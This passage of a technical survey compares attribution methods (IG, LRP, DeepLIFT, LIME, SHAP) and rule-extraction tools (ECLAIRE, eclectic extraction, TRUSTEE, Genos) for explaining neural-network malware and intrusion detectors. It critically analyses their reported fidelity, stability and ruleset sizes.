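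The two-sign detector described earlier shows a less obvious difference. If $s$ is the SYN sign and $p$ is the port, each 0 or 1, a network that computes $0.1+0.2s+0.1p+0.5sp$ reproduces all four of the detector's scores. With a baseline of no signs, IG gives 0.45 to the SYN sign and 0.35 to the port, the same as the Shapley values. Replacing the last term with $0.5s^2p$ leaves the four scores, and therefore the Shapley values, unchanged, but IG then gives 0.53 to the SYN sign and 0.27 to the port.

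The two networks differ only when a sign is half present, which never happens in a real flow. So the complaint that LIME and SHAP depend on impossible traffic also applies to IG. In this example SHAP does better, because it queries only the four combinations of present and absent signs and gives both networks the same explanation.

### LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, who developed it for image classifiers. It starts with the score at the output and passes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron's share, called its relevance, goes to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. A common version is the ε-rule, which *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological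 images using explanation methods* writes as

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}\bigr)}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what it receives from neuron $i$ in the layer below, which is that neuron's output times the weight of the connection. Suppose a neuron with relevance 0.8 receives 3 from the SYN sign and 1 from the port. The SYN sign then gets 0.6 and the port 0.2. The small number ε prevents division by almost zero when contributions cancel out. Apart from the little that ε absorbs, the total is the same in every layer:

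$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=F(x)\qquad\text{for every layer } l$$

DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the actual input with its response to a reference input, which plays the same role as IG's baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, require the contributions to add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\Delta t,\qquad m_{\Delta x\Delta t}=\frac{C_{\Delta x\Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

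Δ means the difference from the reference, $t$ is the output, and the multiplier $m$ is the contribution per unit of change. When a neuron applies a function to a single input, its multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT combines the multipliers of successive layers with a chain rule, as with gradients. It multiplies them along each path from a feature to the output and adds up the products.

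In the SYN example, the score changes by 1 over 200 packets, so the multiplier is 0.005 and the contribution is again 1. DeepLIFT computes this in a single backward pass, whereas IG needs many gradients.

This shortcut can produce inconsistent explanations because the chain rule is exact for gradients but not, in general, for differences over a finite step. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two networks that produce the same output for every input, but that LRP and DeepLIFT each explain differently from one another. A developer who retrains a detector could therefore see its explanations change even though its behaviour has not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP does not have this problem.

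DeepLIFT's basic rule also has trouble explaining alarms that require two signs together. If a network computes the smaller of two features, the rule gives all the credit to one of them. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately, which brings the result closer to Shapley values.

### Six explainers on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues compared three white-box explainers (plain gradients, IG and LRP) with three sampling-based ones (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA). They left out DeepLIFT because of its close relation to IG. They rebuilt four published security systems, none of which analyzes network traffic:

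| System | Task | Network | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware, from app properties | Feed-forward, two hidden layers | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | Feed-forward, two hidden layers | 10,000 files | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware, from bytecode | Convolutional, as in image recognition | 2,123 apps | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Security flaws in C and C++ code | Recurrent, which reads a sequence item by item | 39,757 snippets | 90.8% |

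LEMNA is a method that Guo and colleagues designed for security. Like LIME, it queries the model with altered inputs, but it fits a weighted mixture of $K$ linear models instead of one:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j\,(\beta_j\cdot x+\epsilon_j)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the weight of each linear model, $\beta_j$ contains its coefficients and $\epsilon_j$ is random error. Combining several linear models lets LEMNA approximate a curved boundary between classes. A penalty called the fused lasso pushes the coefficients of neighbouring features, such as adjacent bytes of code, towards similar values. Guo and colleagues reported that LEMNA had much higher fidelity than existing methods when explaining classifiers that detect PDF malware or find where functions begin in compiled programs.

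Warnecke and colleagues judged the six explainers on descriptive accuracy, sparsity, completeness, stability, efficiency and robustness. Other studies have since used these criteria as a template.

**Descriptive accuracy** is their measure of fidelity. They remove the $k$ features an explanation ranks highest and record the network's score for the class it originally predicted, $c$:

$$DA_k(x,f)=f(x\mid x_1=0,\dots,x_k=0)_c$$

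If the features really mattered, the score should fall quickly as $k$ grows. The area under the curve of score against $k$ summarizes this fall, and a smaller area is better.

| Explainer | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
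| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

IG and LRP did best overall, and on DAMD they were the only methods whose top features had a real effect on the score. But access to the weights did not guarantee better explanations, since plain gradients did slightly worse on average than LIME. LEMNA did worse than LIME on all four systems, including Mimicus+, a reconstruction of the LEMNA paper's PDF classifier. At least for IG and LRP, the results also contradict the claim that white-box explainers are unsuited to feed-forward and recurrent networks.

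**Sparsity** means giving most features a score near zero, so an analyst has few to review. For one malicious Android app, LRP gave 14 features a relative score above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048 features a score that high. All three white-box methods were sparser on average than any sampling-based method.

**Completeness** means that an explainer can produce a usable explanation for every input. Sampling-based explainers can fail when none of the altered versions of an input changes the model's answer. Warnecke and colleagues found that at least about 5% of the versions should fall into the opposite class. In Drebin+, only 31% of the benign apps reached that level, compared with 97.1% of the malicious apps. Their appendix gives the benign figure as 32.6% in one place and 24.2% in another, but most benign apps fall short on any of these figures.

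A few features make an app malicious, so removing them makes it look benign, but removing features from a benign app usually leaves it benign. In one case, SHAP returned all zeros for a benign app, while gradients highlighted the touchscreen, the launcher and the internet permission. Such failures matter most when a detector misses an attack, because the analyst then wants to know why it classed the malware as benign.

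Warnecke and colleagues regard several white-box methods as complete by definition, since these methods always compute their scores from the weights. This seems generous, because a plain gradient can be zero for every feature when the score has levelled off. IG has a milder version of this problem with benign apps. If the network also classes the all-zero baseline as benign, there may be almost no difference in score to divide among the features.

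The white-box and sampling-based methods differed most clearly in stability. The white-box methods make no random draws and scored 1.0 on all four systems. None of the sampling-based methods scored above 0.5 on any system, so two explanations of the same input shared at most half of their top features on average. On DAMD, where the comparison used the top 50 features, SHAP scored 0.007, which means that two runs shared less than one of those features on average.

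Gradients and LRP did best on efficiency, taking less than 0.03 seconds per input on every system, while LEMNA averaged over 11 minutes on DAMD. IG and LIME are closer in speed than the paper's summary suggests. The summary puts IG and LRP under 50 milliseconds, but the paper's table lists a mean of 0.3 seconds for IG and 0.21 seconds for LIME. However, LIME's figure excludes the time spent creating and classifying the altered inputs.

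**Robustness** is resistance to deliberate manipulation. Warnecke and colleagues judged it from published attacks rather than new experiments, and gave all six methods the lowest rating. Attackers who know a network's weights can alter an input to make a white-box explainer return whatever explanation they want, without changing the predicted class. These attacks mostly target images, and applying them to code or app features without breaking the program would take further work.

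### What the explanations showed

The white-box explanations also revealed what the systems had learned. In Mimicus+, IG gave high scores to counts of JavaScript elements, which appeared in 88% of the malicious PDFs and about 6% of the benign ones. JavaScript is therefore a reasonable signal, but an attacker might evade the detector by hiding or avoiding it. Other high-ranking features, such as the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document, had no evident link to security and were probably artifacts of the dataset.

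For DAMD, LRP and IG picked out the same instruction sequences in every member of a malware family. In the GoldDream family, the sequence belonged to a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls. For VulDeePecker, many of the highlighted items were semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests the network had overfitted its training data.

One VulDeePecker example shows why a plausible explanation may not be a faithful one. The code copies 100 characters into a buffer that holds 50. LIME highlighted the copying instruction, where the flaw is, while IG highlighted an earlier instruction that fills the source with characters. A programmer would prefer LIME's explanation, but IG's would be the faithful one if the network relied on the earlier instruction. Average descriptive accuracy on this system doesn't show which is more faithful here, because LIME and IG scored almost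 the same (0.571 and 0.574).

### How far the comparison can be trusted

One objection is that LIME had too few samples. Warnecke and colleagues gave it 500 altered versions of each input, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in their own experiments. Some DAMD inputs have about 500,000 features, and no linear fit to 500 points can rank that many reliably. LIME's stability of 0.040 on DAMD is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with more samples.

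Sample size does not fully explain LIME's instability. Mimicus+ has 135 features, and VulDeePecker's snippets are at most 50 tokens long. In both cases LIME had several altered versions of the input per feature, but its stability was still only 0.446. More samples would probably help, but these figures suggest that LIME can be unstable even on small inputs.

Another objection is that the study's way of removing features could favour IG. On Drebin+ and Mimicus+, the study sets them to zero. If IG's baseline is also all zeros, the test measures almost the same change that IG uses to compute its scores. But this does not easily explain why IG beat LIME and SHAP, because they also set features to zero to create their altered versions of the input.

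A more serious problem is that removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem with similar tests on images, where the score may fall because the removed feature mattered or only because the altered image is unlike the training data. They could not find an empirical test that separated a bad explanation from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the data, so they relied on axioms instead.

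The ranking may also differ for network traffic, which none of the four systems analyzes. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence that IG and LRP work better than sampling methods on neural networks with very many features, and that white-box methods in general are repeatable, but not that the same ranking holds for every task.

### If you can't get the weights

Warnecke and colleagues also tested a workaround for people without access to a network's weights. They queried the original Drebin+ and Mimicus+ networks, used the outputs to train substitute networks with one, two or three hidden layers, and explained the substitutes with LRP. About 70% of the top ten features matched those that LRP found in the original network for Drebin+, and about 55% matched for Mimicus+.

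They consider this a good alternative to LIME or SHAP, and it removes random variation once the substitute is trained. But the explanation then describes the substitute network, which is itself a surrogate for the original. Even on Drebin+, about three of the top ten features were wrong by LRP's standard. The method also assumes unlimited queries, which a vendor may not allow.

### White-box explainers on network traffic

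*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) applied IG, LRP and DeepLIFT to neural networks trained for intrusion detection on NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017 and RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, which has 31 million flows from live traffic with 29 features each. The study kept the six criteria but changed several of the tests, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

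Descriptive accuracy was measured by removing the top features from both the training and test data, then retraining the network. On SIMARGL2021, removing the features that IG or LRP ranked highest lowered accuracy from about 0.7 to 0.3. On CIC-IDS-2017, accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.79 for IG and DeepLIFT, and it stayed level or rose for LRP. This is weak evidence about fidelity, because a retrained network can replace a missing feature with a correlated one even if the original network depended on it.

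IG, DeepLIFT and LRP each gave the same top features all three times they explained a single flow. Their rankings over many flows were less consistent. On CIC-IDS-2017, the three runs shared 55% of their top 20 features for IG, 60% for DeepLIFT and 65% for LRP. These methods are deterministic once the network, baseline and flows are fixed, so the variation probably came from using different flows or retrained networks.

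Their completeness test is the most informative, although it measures something closer to fidelity. They took 100 flows from each class, changed each flow's two highest-ranked features in small steps, and counted the explanation as valid if the predicted class changed.

| Dataset | DeepLIFT | IG | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMARGL2021 | 0–24% | 84–95% | 96–100% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 43–100% | 0–83% | 0–97% |
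| NSL-KDD | 3–30% | 3–46% | 5–33% |

Each range runs from the worst class to the best. For port scans in CIC-IDS-2017, DeepLIFT's top features changed the prediction in 98% of cases, IG's in 31% and LRP's in none. Low figures are partly due to the test's design, because memory problems limited it to two features and a network may need more than two before its prediction changes. But the wide gaps between methods are hard to reconcile with the paper's view that a wrong white-box explanation probably points to a fault in the model. If three explainers with the same access to the network disagree this much about which features matter most, at least some of the fault must lie with the explainers.

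DeepLIFT was also very slow on large batches. It took 1,324 seconds to explain 10,000 flows from CIC-IDS-2017, compared with 0.9 for LRP and 0.4 for IG. This is probably due to the software rather than the method, because Arreche and Abdallah used the SHAP package's DeepExplainer, which they describe as an enhanced version of DeepLIFT. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that this extension, DeepSHAP, uses a distribution of reference inputs instead of a single one.

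They then compared these results with their earlier tests of LIME and SHAP on the same datasets. The white-box methods did slightly better overall, but their rankings were less stable over many flows. SHAP did as well or better on completeness for every class of NSL-KDD, and explained single flows faster. The white-box methods did better in a simulated attack on the explanations, but that attack was designed to fool LIME and SHAP, so the result does not show how well IG or LRP would withstand an attack aimed at gradients.

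Arreche and Abdallah recommend white-box methods over LIME and SHAP where possible, but advise against using any of these methods in production yet. They want better resistance to attack and proof that the explanations are valid.

### What access to the weights does not solve

Someone still has to choose a baseline. A black image is a natural choice for image recognition, but network traffic has no obvious equivalent. The SYN flood flow at the start had a duration of zero and no bytes in either direction. With an all-zero baseline, these features equal their baseline values, so IG gives them exactly zero, even though a connection that carries no data is part of the attack pattern. DeepLIFT does the same with an all-zero reference, and LRP gives no relevance to an input of zero.

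A typical benign flow might be a better baseline, but a DNS lookup and a large download are both benign and would give different explanations. For the two-sign detector, a benign flow to a rare port is also a reasonable baseline. Measured from that baseline, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and the whole 0.7 increase is attributed to the SYN sign. Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes using several baselines. SHAP users face much the same decision when they choose background data.

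These methods also need a neural network. The scores of random forests and XGBoost change in jumps, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere. The equivalent for those models is TreeSHAP. An outside auditor without the weights or trees can use neither approach directly.

IG still produces a list of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses. Like SHAP, IG gives scores of 0.45 and 0.35 for both the detector that needs two signs and the one that needs only the SYN sign, provided the second network simply adds the signs' effects. To learn whether the alarm needed a rare port, an analyst would need a different kind of explanation, such as an if-then rule.

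## The case for rules extracted from the network

An extracted rule such as "if unanswered SYN packets and a rare port, then alarm" shows that the alarm needs both signs. It also predicts an alarm for every flow that meets its conditions, so anyone who can query the detector can look for flows where the rule fails.

Ables, Childers and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eclectic Rule Extraction for Explainability of Deep Neural Network based Intrusion Detection* that an explainer should itself be readable. People attach explainers to neural networks because they can't follow how the networks reach their decisions. If they can't follow the explainer either, they have no more reason to trust it than the network. Ables and colleagues count LIME and SHAP as opaque, which is fair to say of their scores but not of their published procedures.

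### Three ways to extract rules

Rule extraction methods differ in how much of the network they use. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) reviews three families: pedagogical, decompositional and eclectic.

A pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The simplest version runs the training flows through the network, replaces their true labels with the network's predictions, and trains a decision tree on the result. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is a rule. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in the 1990s, also generates new inputs and uses the network to label them. Its splits can take the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". Pedagogical methods are fast and work with any architecture, but the generated flows, like LIME's altered ones, may violate network protocols.

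A decompositional method also uses activations, the outputs of the neurons inside the network. DeepRED (2016), for example, works back from the output one layer at a time. It first finds rules such as "if neuron 4 is above 0.5 and neuron 9 is below 0.3, then attack". Analysts can't use rules about neurons, so DeepRED replaces each condition with rules about the layer below, until only input features remain.

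The number of rules can explode along the way. Suppose each of the two conditions has three different rules in the layer below that can make it true, and each of those rules has two conditions of its own. Combining them gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules with four conditions each. If each of those conditions again has three rules one layer further down, each of the nine rules becomes 3⁴ = 81 rules, for a total of 729.

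Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this explosion with an algorithm called ECLAIRE. It treats all the conditions of a rule about neurons as one yes-or-no question, records the answer for every training example, and trains a tree to predict the answer directly from the input features. There is nothing left to combine. They prove that, with the tree software they used, the running time grows no faster than

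$$dN^3m$$

where $d$ is the number of hidden layers (the layers between input and output), $N$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the largest number of neurons in a layer. This is far better than exponential growth, but doubling the number of flows could still multiply the time by eight.

Eclectic methods combine the two approaches, but papers differ on which methods count as eclectic. Ables and colleagues describe a version that extracts a ruleset from each hidden layer and then pools the rulesets. ECLAIRE fits that description, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues class it as decompositional and use "eclectic" only for a variant that also works from the raw inputs.

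### The eclectic algorithm, line by line

The algorithm of Ables and colleagues needs a trained network, the training flows $X$ and ordinary software for training decision trees. It has these steps:

1. Start with an empty ruleset.
2. Run the flows through the network and record the labels it predicts, $Y'$.
3. Take one hidden layer and record its activations for every flow, $X'$.
4. Train a first tree to predict $Y'$ from $X'$.
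5. Read off this tree's rules and apply them to $X'$, which gives every flow a new label, $\hat{Y}$.
6. Train a second tree to predict $\hat{Y}$ from the original features $X$.
7. Add the second tree's rules to the ruleset.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for every other hidden layer.

The first tree's rules are about neurons, so the algorithm uses them only to produce labels. People read the second tree's rules, which are about features such as duration and port.

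To classify a new flow, the system uses the first matching rule in its list. Every tree sorts a flow into exactly one leaf, so a network with two hidden layers can yield two matching rules for the same flow. If they disagree, the order of the list determines the classification. Ables and colleagues shuffled the list for each of five test runs, but their tables report variation only in running time, so it is unclear how often the classification changed.

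### How large the rulesets are, and how well they match

Ables and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The networks classified 93.7% of test flows correctly on UNSW-NB15 and 93.1% on CIC-IDS-2017. In the table below, agreement is the share of test flows that the ruleset and the network label the same way, and accuracy is the share that the ruleset labels correctly.

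| Dataset | Limit on each tree | Rules | Conditions per rule (mean) | Agreement | Accuracy | Extraction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | None | 2,380 | 15.8 | 99.1% | 93.6% | 1,610 s |
| UNSW-NB15 | 500 leaves | 946 | 13.1 | 99.0% | 93.6% | 993 s |
| UNSW-NB15 | 10 leaves | 19 | 4.2 | 94.7% | 90.9% | 60 s |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | None | 1,686 | 14.2 | 99.9% | 93.1% | 9,504 s |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 100 leaves | 188 | 8.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 1,792 s |
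| CIC-IDS-2017 | 10 leaves | 20 | 4.7 | 97.6% | 91.5% | 664 s |

The paper's abstract gives 99.9% agreement between the ruleset and the network for both datasets, but only the result for CIC-IDS-2017 was that high. The best result for UNSW-NB15 was 99.1%, so the ruleset disagreed with the network about nine times as often as the abstract implies.

The largest ruleset contains about 37,600 conditions, too many for anyone to read in full. Ables and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest counting how often each rule applies and how often it is right, so that people can start with the most important rules. This ranking would probably favour common traffic over rare attacks. An analyst investigating a single alarm needs to read only the matching rule, though it may have 16 conditions.

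The 188-rule set for CIC-IDS-2017 is the most encouraging result. Limiting the trees to 100 leaves cut the number of rules by almost nine-tenths and the extraction time by four-fifths, while agreement with the network fell by only 0.1 points. On UNSW-NB15, the ruleset short enough to read in a few minutes gives a different label from the network on about one flow in 19. A system could at least withhold the rule in those cases, since it can compare the rule's label with the network's before showing the analyst anything.

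The algorithm should also scale to deeper networks. It trains two trees per hidden layer, so its running time should be proportional to the number of similar layers, although Ables and colleagues describe the growth as polynomial in one place and exponential in another. Their timings support proportional growth. Extraction from the two layers of the UNSW-NB15 network took 768 and 828 seconds separately, and 1,610 seconds together.

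### What the hidden layers add

Ables and colleagues argue that a pedagogical tree can't be trustworthy because it ignores the network's weights. Their own algorithm may not be much more trustworthy. It trains its second tree on the original features and the labels $\hat{Y}$, so the hidden layer can influence that tree only by changing those labels. If $\hat{Y}$ equals $Y'$, step 6 is the same as the pedagogical method.

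If the trees can grow without limit, the two sets of labels should be the same on the training data. In a network of this kind, everything after a hidden layer depends only on that layer's activations, so two flows with identical activations always get the same label. A tree of unlimited size can keep splitting until it reproduces every label, apart from rounding errors, and the hidden layer then has no effect on the second tree.

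The published figures fit this explanation. On UNSW-NB15, the first hidden layer alone gave 1,391 rules and the second gave 1,396. Both sets averaged 15.5 conditions per rule and agreed with the network on 99.0% of flows. On CIC-IDS-2017, the layers gave 905 and 909 rules, each set with an average of 14.1 conditions per rule and 99.9% agreement. Such similar rulesets would be surprising if the layers contributed different information. The individual rules differ, since pooling the layers gives far more rules than either one alone, but the tree software chooses at random between equally good splits, which could account for much of that difference.

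When the trees have a size limit, the first tree makes mistakes and the hidden layer can affect the result. Comparing the ruleset with a plain pedagogical tree of the same size could show whether this helps, but Ables and colleagues report no such comparison.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do report one for ECLAIRE, but none of their six tasks involves security. Fidelity is again the rate at which the rules agree with the network.

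| Task | Pedagogical tree: fidelity | Rules | ECLAIRE: fidelity | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (synthetic) | 53.0% | 1 | 91.4% | 87 |
| Breast cancer, tissue-marker subtype | 93.0% | 22 | 94.7% | 48 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% | 13 | 89.4% | 30 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 85.4% | 58 | 87.4% | 396 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.1% | 151 | 94.6% | 1,485 |
| Letter recognition | 60.3% | 468 | 55.7% | 1,219 |

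ECLAIRE has a large advantage on XOR because the label depends on two features in combination. Each example consists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1. Neither number is informative on its own, so a tree that splits on one feature at a time has no good first split. The pedagogical tree gave every example the same label, but ECLAIRE could use neurons in the network that had already combined the two numbers.

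Few detection problems are likely to be as awkward as XOR. In the two-sign detector, each sign raises the score somewhat on its own, so an ordinary tree can find both. On the five tasks other than XOR, ECLAIRE gained at most two points and lost almost five on letter recognition, while producing two to ten times as many rules. It also took 2,931 seconds on MiniBooNE, compared with 87 for the pedagogical tree.

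Access to the hidden layers can even make the rules worse. An updated version of DeepRED reached 86.4% fidelity on MiniBooNE, almost eight points below the pedagogical tree, and only 4.1% on letter recognition. To finish within the six-hour limit, it had to prune its trees so heavily that the rules no longer matched the network.

ECLAIRE's success on XOR is also weak evidence about how well the algorithm of Ables and colleagues works. ECLAIRE records which rule about neurons each example satisfied and trains a separate tree for each of those rules, so some of the hidden layer's structure carries over, whereas Ables and colleagues keep only the final label. Their claim that eclectic rules deserve more trust than pedagogical ones is therefore unproven, and for unlimited trees it is probably wrong. Israel (2026), in *Temporal Eclectic Rule Extraction*, proposes extending the approach to recurrent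 networks on similar grounds, but has not yet published results.

### What 99.1% agreement allows

Even an accurate agreement rate can be misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million flows (1%) are attacks, and the network flags exactly those. A ruleset that agrees with the network on 99.1% of flows labels the other 9,000 differently. If all 9,000 are attacks, the ruleset reproduces only 1,000 of the network's 10,000 alarms. A single rule that labels every flow benign would agree with the network on 99.0% of flows.

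More generally, if $A$ is the agreement rate and $p$ is the share of flows the network flags, the share of alarms that the rules fail to reproduce can be as high as

$$\frac{1-A}{p}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With 1% of flows flagged, this is 90% for an agreement rate of 99.1%, 20% for 99.8% and 10% for 99.9%.

These are worst cases. The 9,000 mismatches could also all be benign flows, in which case the rules would reproduce every alarm but add 9,000 that the network never raised. The agreement rate would also change if the traffic mix differed from the test data. Judging how well the rules explain alarms requires the agreement rate for flagged flows alone, which Ables and colleagues do not give.

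The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a better summary. Here, precision is the share of the ruleset's alarms that the network also raised, and recall is the share of the network's alarms that the ruleset reproduced. In the worst case above, precision is 1 and recall is 0.1, so F1 is only 0.18 despite the 99.1% agreement.

### TRUSTEE and the shortcuts it exposed

The best evidence that extracted rules are useful comes from a pedagogical method, the kind Ables and colleagues trust least. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) present TRUSTEE, which takes any trained model and its training data and produces a decision tree with a "trust report" about it. They measure fidelity by F1 for classifiers and by R-squared for models that output a continuous score.

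They wanted to find out whether a model with excellent test results had learned anything that would hold outside the laboratory, or had only found a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in this dataset but has nothing to do with the task. An ordinary test can't reveal a shortcut, because the test flows come from the same recordings as the training flows and contain it too.

TRUSTEE uses imitation learning, with the model as the teacher and the tree as the student. In general, the student makes predictions, the teacher supplies its own answers, and the student trains again with those corrections. The user can limit the tree's size so that an expert can read it.

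A small change in the training sample can produce a very different tree, so TRUSTEE builds several candidates. It measures how often each pair makes the same decision and keeps the tree with the highest average agreement. Suppose trees A and B agree on 99% of flows, but C agrees with each of them on only 90%. A and B average 94.5% and C averages 90%, so TRUSTEE discards C. This makes TRUSTEE less likely to choose an unusual tree, though all the candidates could still make the same mistake.

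In a 2023 talk of the same title, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2023) described a neural network that detects VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted tunnel. The tree showed that the network relied on byte 23 of its input. This byte belongs to the header of the PCAP file, the standard format for recorded packets, rather than to the traffic itself, and helps to specify the type of link on which the traffic was recorded. When the researchers tampered with the header bytes, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.955 to 0.398.

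That last test used the detector itself, which matters because a tree is only a surrogate and a suspicious split could be the tree's own mistake. The drop in F1 confirmed that the detector also depended on the pattern found in the tree. Developers can use even an imperfect surrogate to find possible problems if they then check them on the original model.

Jacobs and colleagues stress that one confirmed shortcut proves a model has a problem, but failing to find one does not show that the model is sound. A small tree covers the model's most common decisions, so it may miss a shortcut that affects only one rare attack.

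In a January 2025 editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report on nine models, all with F1 scores close to 1, from eight published papers. The nine include the VPN detector and a detector for attacks on Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory. Using TRUSTEE, they concluded that none of the models could be relied on outside its original setting, and they traced every failure to the training data.

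This doesn't show how common such failures are. The editorial was not peer reviewed, comes from the developers of TRUSTEE, and describes its selection of papers as informal. One of the models chooses the quality of streamed video, which is not a security task. Still, some of this work was influential. By the end of 2024, the VPN paper had 953 citations and the Heartbleed paper had 4,209.

Willinger and colleagues left out most models trained on CIC-IDS-2017 because they consider the dataset so flawed that including those models would only add examples of the same problem. Ables and colleagues reached 99.9% agreement on this dataset. If their network learned a shortcut from it, a faithful ruleset would contain the shortcut too, and an expert reading the 188 rules might spot it. Ables and colleagues report the size and agreement of their rulesets, but not what the rules revealed about either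 network.

### When the tree is a poor copy

TRUSTEE's trees are not always this informative. Kumar and Thing (2024) applied TRUSTEE to four deep learning detectors: Kitsune, HorusEye, ENIDrift and HELAD. Kitsune uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce normal traffic, and treats a large reproduction error as a sign of attack. Its output is a continuous score, so R-squared is the natural measure of the tree's fidelity.

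Across the detectors and two attack datasets, R-squared ranged from 0.929 to below zero. A negative value means the tree predicted the detector's scores worse than guessing the average score for every input would have. An analyst can learn almost nothing about the detector from the rules in such a tree.

Before pruning, the tree for Kitsune had 66,689 leaves. At ten seconds per leaf, reading them all would take about 185 hours. Pruning reduces the number of scores the tree can output, because each leaf of an ordinary regression tree gives one fixed value. A tree with 20 leaves can output at most 20 different scores, which may be too few to follow an anomaly score that varies continuously.

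Willinger and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree can't imitate every model, and that they have mainly used TRUSTEE on supervised problems, where the training data have labels. An anomaly detector such as Kitsune learns from normal traffic without attack labels. The poor results are therefore a reason to check TRUSTEE's fidelity before using it on such detectors, but not evidence against using it on ordinary classifiers.

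Kumar and Thing also ran SHAP on the detectors. Its agreement with TRUSTEE ranged from 0 to 0.381, so a developer's view of which features matter could depend heavily on the tool they choose. Where TRUSTEE's tree has low fidelity, the disagreement is not evidence against SHAP. Their comparison of stability is harder to use, because SHAP is more stable in their table but they conclude that TRUSTEE is.

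### Rules from detectors that never saw an attack

Pedagogical methods are hard to apply to anomaly detectors because the available training data may contain only benign traffic. The detector labels nearly all of it normal, so a tree trained on those labels has almost no examples of what the detector would reject. *Genos* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by extracting rules that describe normal traffic and treating everything else as an anomaly.

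Normal traffic is varied, since one server may handle web pages, email and a database. Genos therefore first divides the benign flows into groups. It uses a tree whose splits put flows with similar anomaly scores together. For each group $k$, it then finds the smallest box that contains all the flows the detector accepts:

$$v_i^-\le x_i\le v_i^+\qquad\text{for every feature } i$$

Here $v_i^-$ and $v_i^+$ are the lowest and highest values of feature $i$ among those flows.

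The detector may also accept flows just outside the box. To find out how far outside, Genos creates artificial flows near each side of the box and queries the detector. It moves step by step towards flows that the detector scores as less normal, until the detector rejects one or Genos reaches a step limit. This gives a wider set of bounds. The method needs neither attack data nor access to the detector's internals, but the artificial flows may represent traffic that can't exist, and a bound could then depend on how the detector treats them.

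Li and colleagues tested Genos on four types of anomaly detector, using CIC-IDS-2017 and TON-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. The rules agreed with the detectors on 97.79% of samples overall. On TON-IoT, each detector needed fewer than 30 rules, which caught every attack in all nine categories. Ables and colleagues needed many more rules for similar agreement, although their detectors and test data were different.

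The rules also accepted only about 98.1% of normal traffic on average. In the earlier example of a million flows, 990,000 are benign, so a false alarm rate of 1.9% would produce about 18,800 false alarms alongside the 10,000 attacks. Genos can repair the ruleset when operators report false alarms. It finds the group of flows responsible and adds rules for that group only.

Genos outperformed TRUSTEE and two other tree-based methods, most of which detected attacks poorly. But Li and colleagues gave all of them only benign data, and TRUSTEE was not designed for that setting. The result shows that Genos is the better choice when no attack data exist, but it doesn't show which is better when they do.

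For a single alarm, Genos shows which bounds the flow broke and by how much. In one example, an attacker checked whether port 9000 was open, using a flow of two packets that lasted 0.663 seconds. The relevant rule required a port no higher than 1883, more than 116 packets and a duration above 13 seconds. Most normal traffic in TON-IoT uses MQTT (a messaging protocol for connected devices), whose standard port is 1883, so a short flow to another port stands out.

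An analyst can understand this explanation at once and see its weakness. A short visit to a harmless web page normally uses port 80 or 443, which the rule allows, but could still fall outside the bounds on packets and duration. The rule describes normal traffic on one test network, so it could raise many false alarms on a network with more varied traffic. A developer can see this risk by reading the bounds before deployment, which would be harder with an anomaly score alone.

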